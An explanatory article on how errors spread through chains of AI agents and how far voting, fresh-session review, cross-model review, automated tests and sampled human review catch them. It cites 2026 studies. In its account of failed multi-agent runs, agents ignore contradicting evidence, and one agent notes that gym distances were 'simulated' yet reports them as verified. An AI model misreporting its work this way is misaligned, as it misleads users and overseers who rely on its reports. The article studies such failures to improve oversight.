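AI agents often work in a chain, each using the previous one's output. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a chain that looks up the official hazard warnings for chemicals. One agent finds the substance's page on a European Union website, a second saves it as images, and a third reads the warnings from the images. The researchers replaced the third agent with three different models that vote on each warning.

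If the first agent finds the page for the wrong substance, all three readers receive that page. If they read it perfectly, they all agree on the wrong warnings. Using better models as readers, or more of them, cannot help because the mistake happened before they received the page.

The rule that combines the answers can also fail, for example by discarding a warning that two readers reported. Let *u* be the chance that an earlier stage fails, *v* the chance that the vote itself goes wrong, and *m* the chance that most of the readers are wrong. If these are independent, then:

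chance of a wrong result = *u* + (1 − *u*) × (*v* + (1 − *v*) × *m*)

For example, if *u* is 5% and each reader is wrong 10% of the time, a chain with one reader fails 14.5% of the time. With three independent readers and a perfect vote, *m* is 2.8% and the chain fails 7.7% of the time. Five readers bring this down to 5.8%, but adding more can't bring it below 5%. If the vote goes wrong 1% of the time, the chain with three readers fails 8.6% of the time.

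Tunctürk and colleagues tested the readers on saved copies of correct pages, so they did not measure how often earlier stages failed. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 90. The vote was wrong once, after a Gemini call failed and left two readers who had to agree. Voting gave good protection against the weaker models' mistakes, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have been at least as reliable. Nine substances, each tested ten times, are too few to show which method is more reliable.

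*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the runs where this could be measured, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In one system, about a fifth of the failures began when the agent in charge gave the others a garbled version of the user's request or a different task. A reviewer that compares the finished work with that task will find that they match, so it needs to see the user's original request to catch the error.

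In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

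These figures come only from failed runs. Any runs in which agents noticed contradictory evidence, recovered and succeeded, however common, are missing from the sample, just as aviation databases omit the errors that crews catch. The study therefore shows how errors get through, but can't be used to estimate how often agents catch them.

### Four ways to make the check more independent

The easiest remedy is to have the copy review the work in a fresh session, where it can't see the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on the same 30 texts. A fresh review scored 28.6% on the combined measure of errors found and complaints that were correct, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh review could be due to chance. On this evidence, teams should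 avoid repeated reviews in the same conversation, but should not expect much from a fresh session alone.

A fresh session can stop a reviewer from following the author's reasoning, but the reviewer still has the same parameters as the author. When Song compared a fresh Claude review with one in the original session, both reviews caught 60% of the errors that either caught. The overlap was 52% for two fresh Claude reviews, so changing the session did not seem to change which errors Claude noticed. It was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4. The reviewer should still receive the sources and the original request, because withholding them would also remove information it needs to check the work.

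Using a different model as the reviewer changes more, but the effect depends heavily on which model reviews which. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 recent contest problems and review their own programs and each other's. The reviewer could not run the program and had to return either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

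| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, the number that failed fell from 33 to 18, so a reviewer that shares the author's parameters can still be useful. Part of the improvement may come from a second attempt at the problem, since the experiment did not test GPT-5.5 starting again without seeing its first program. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three.

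When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. A reviewer that can replace the work can do more harm than one that only raises objections, especially when it is less capable than the author. The best mixed arrangement, with GPT-5.5 writing and Claude reviewing, cost about twice as much as Claude writing alone and was no more accurate. Xiang and colleagues recommend using Claude to review GPT-5.5 and not the reverse, but a team with access to both models should first consider whether the better one could do the job alone.

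Tools that test the work can provide evidence that does not depend on what any model learned. Running a program shows what it does, even if its author and reviewer both expected something else. In the revision experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the most useful feedback came from a program that listed the failed requirements. Running the old and new versions on a few examples might also have saved some of the 13 working programs that GPT-5.5 broke.

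However, a tool can miss a model's error if the standard it applies contains the same error. Suppose a model confuses the smallest circle around three points with the circle that passes through all of them, as several did in the repeat of the 1986 programming experiment. If a copy writes the tests, it may calculate the expected answers in the same wrong way, and the program will pass. Tests based on a trusted reference or on measurements avoid this, but they cannot cover everything. Wang and colleagues had an AI annotator judge which safeguards might have worked for each of the 95 failures. It chose tests for 21% of them, checking the agents' beliefs against the actual state of files or web pages for 43%, and an independent judge that read the ignored evidence for 74%. Nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place to check these judgements.

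A human reviewer brings different experience and can question the task itself. One olympiad proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro treated an equation as true in general after showing it for a single value. The model checking the proof accepted the step, but a mathematician rejected it. Such careful review takes a lot of time, as the mathematicians spent more than 500 hours on the 200 solutions, including several rounds of checking, or over two and a half hours per solution.

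Most teams can therefore have people review only some of the work, and must choose which. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest calling in a person when the agents disagree, though they did not test this. It would help with errors that only one agent makes, but agents that share a misconception or read the same wrong page do not disagree. Suppose an author makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewing copy flags 60 of them, with no false alarms. People who check only the flagged cases will miss the other 40. If they also check a random 100 of the 940 cases that the copy accepted, they will find about four of those errors. Most of the missed errors will remain, but the sample will show that the copy is missing some and roughly how many.
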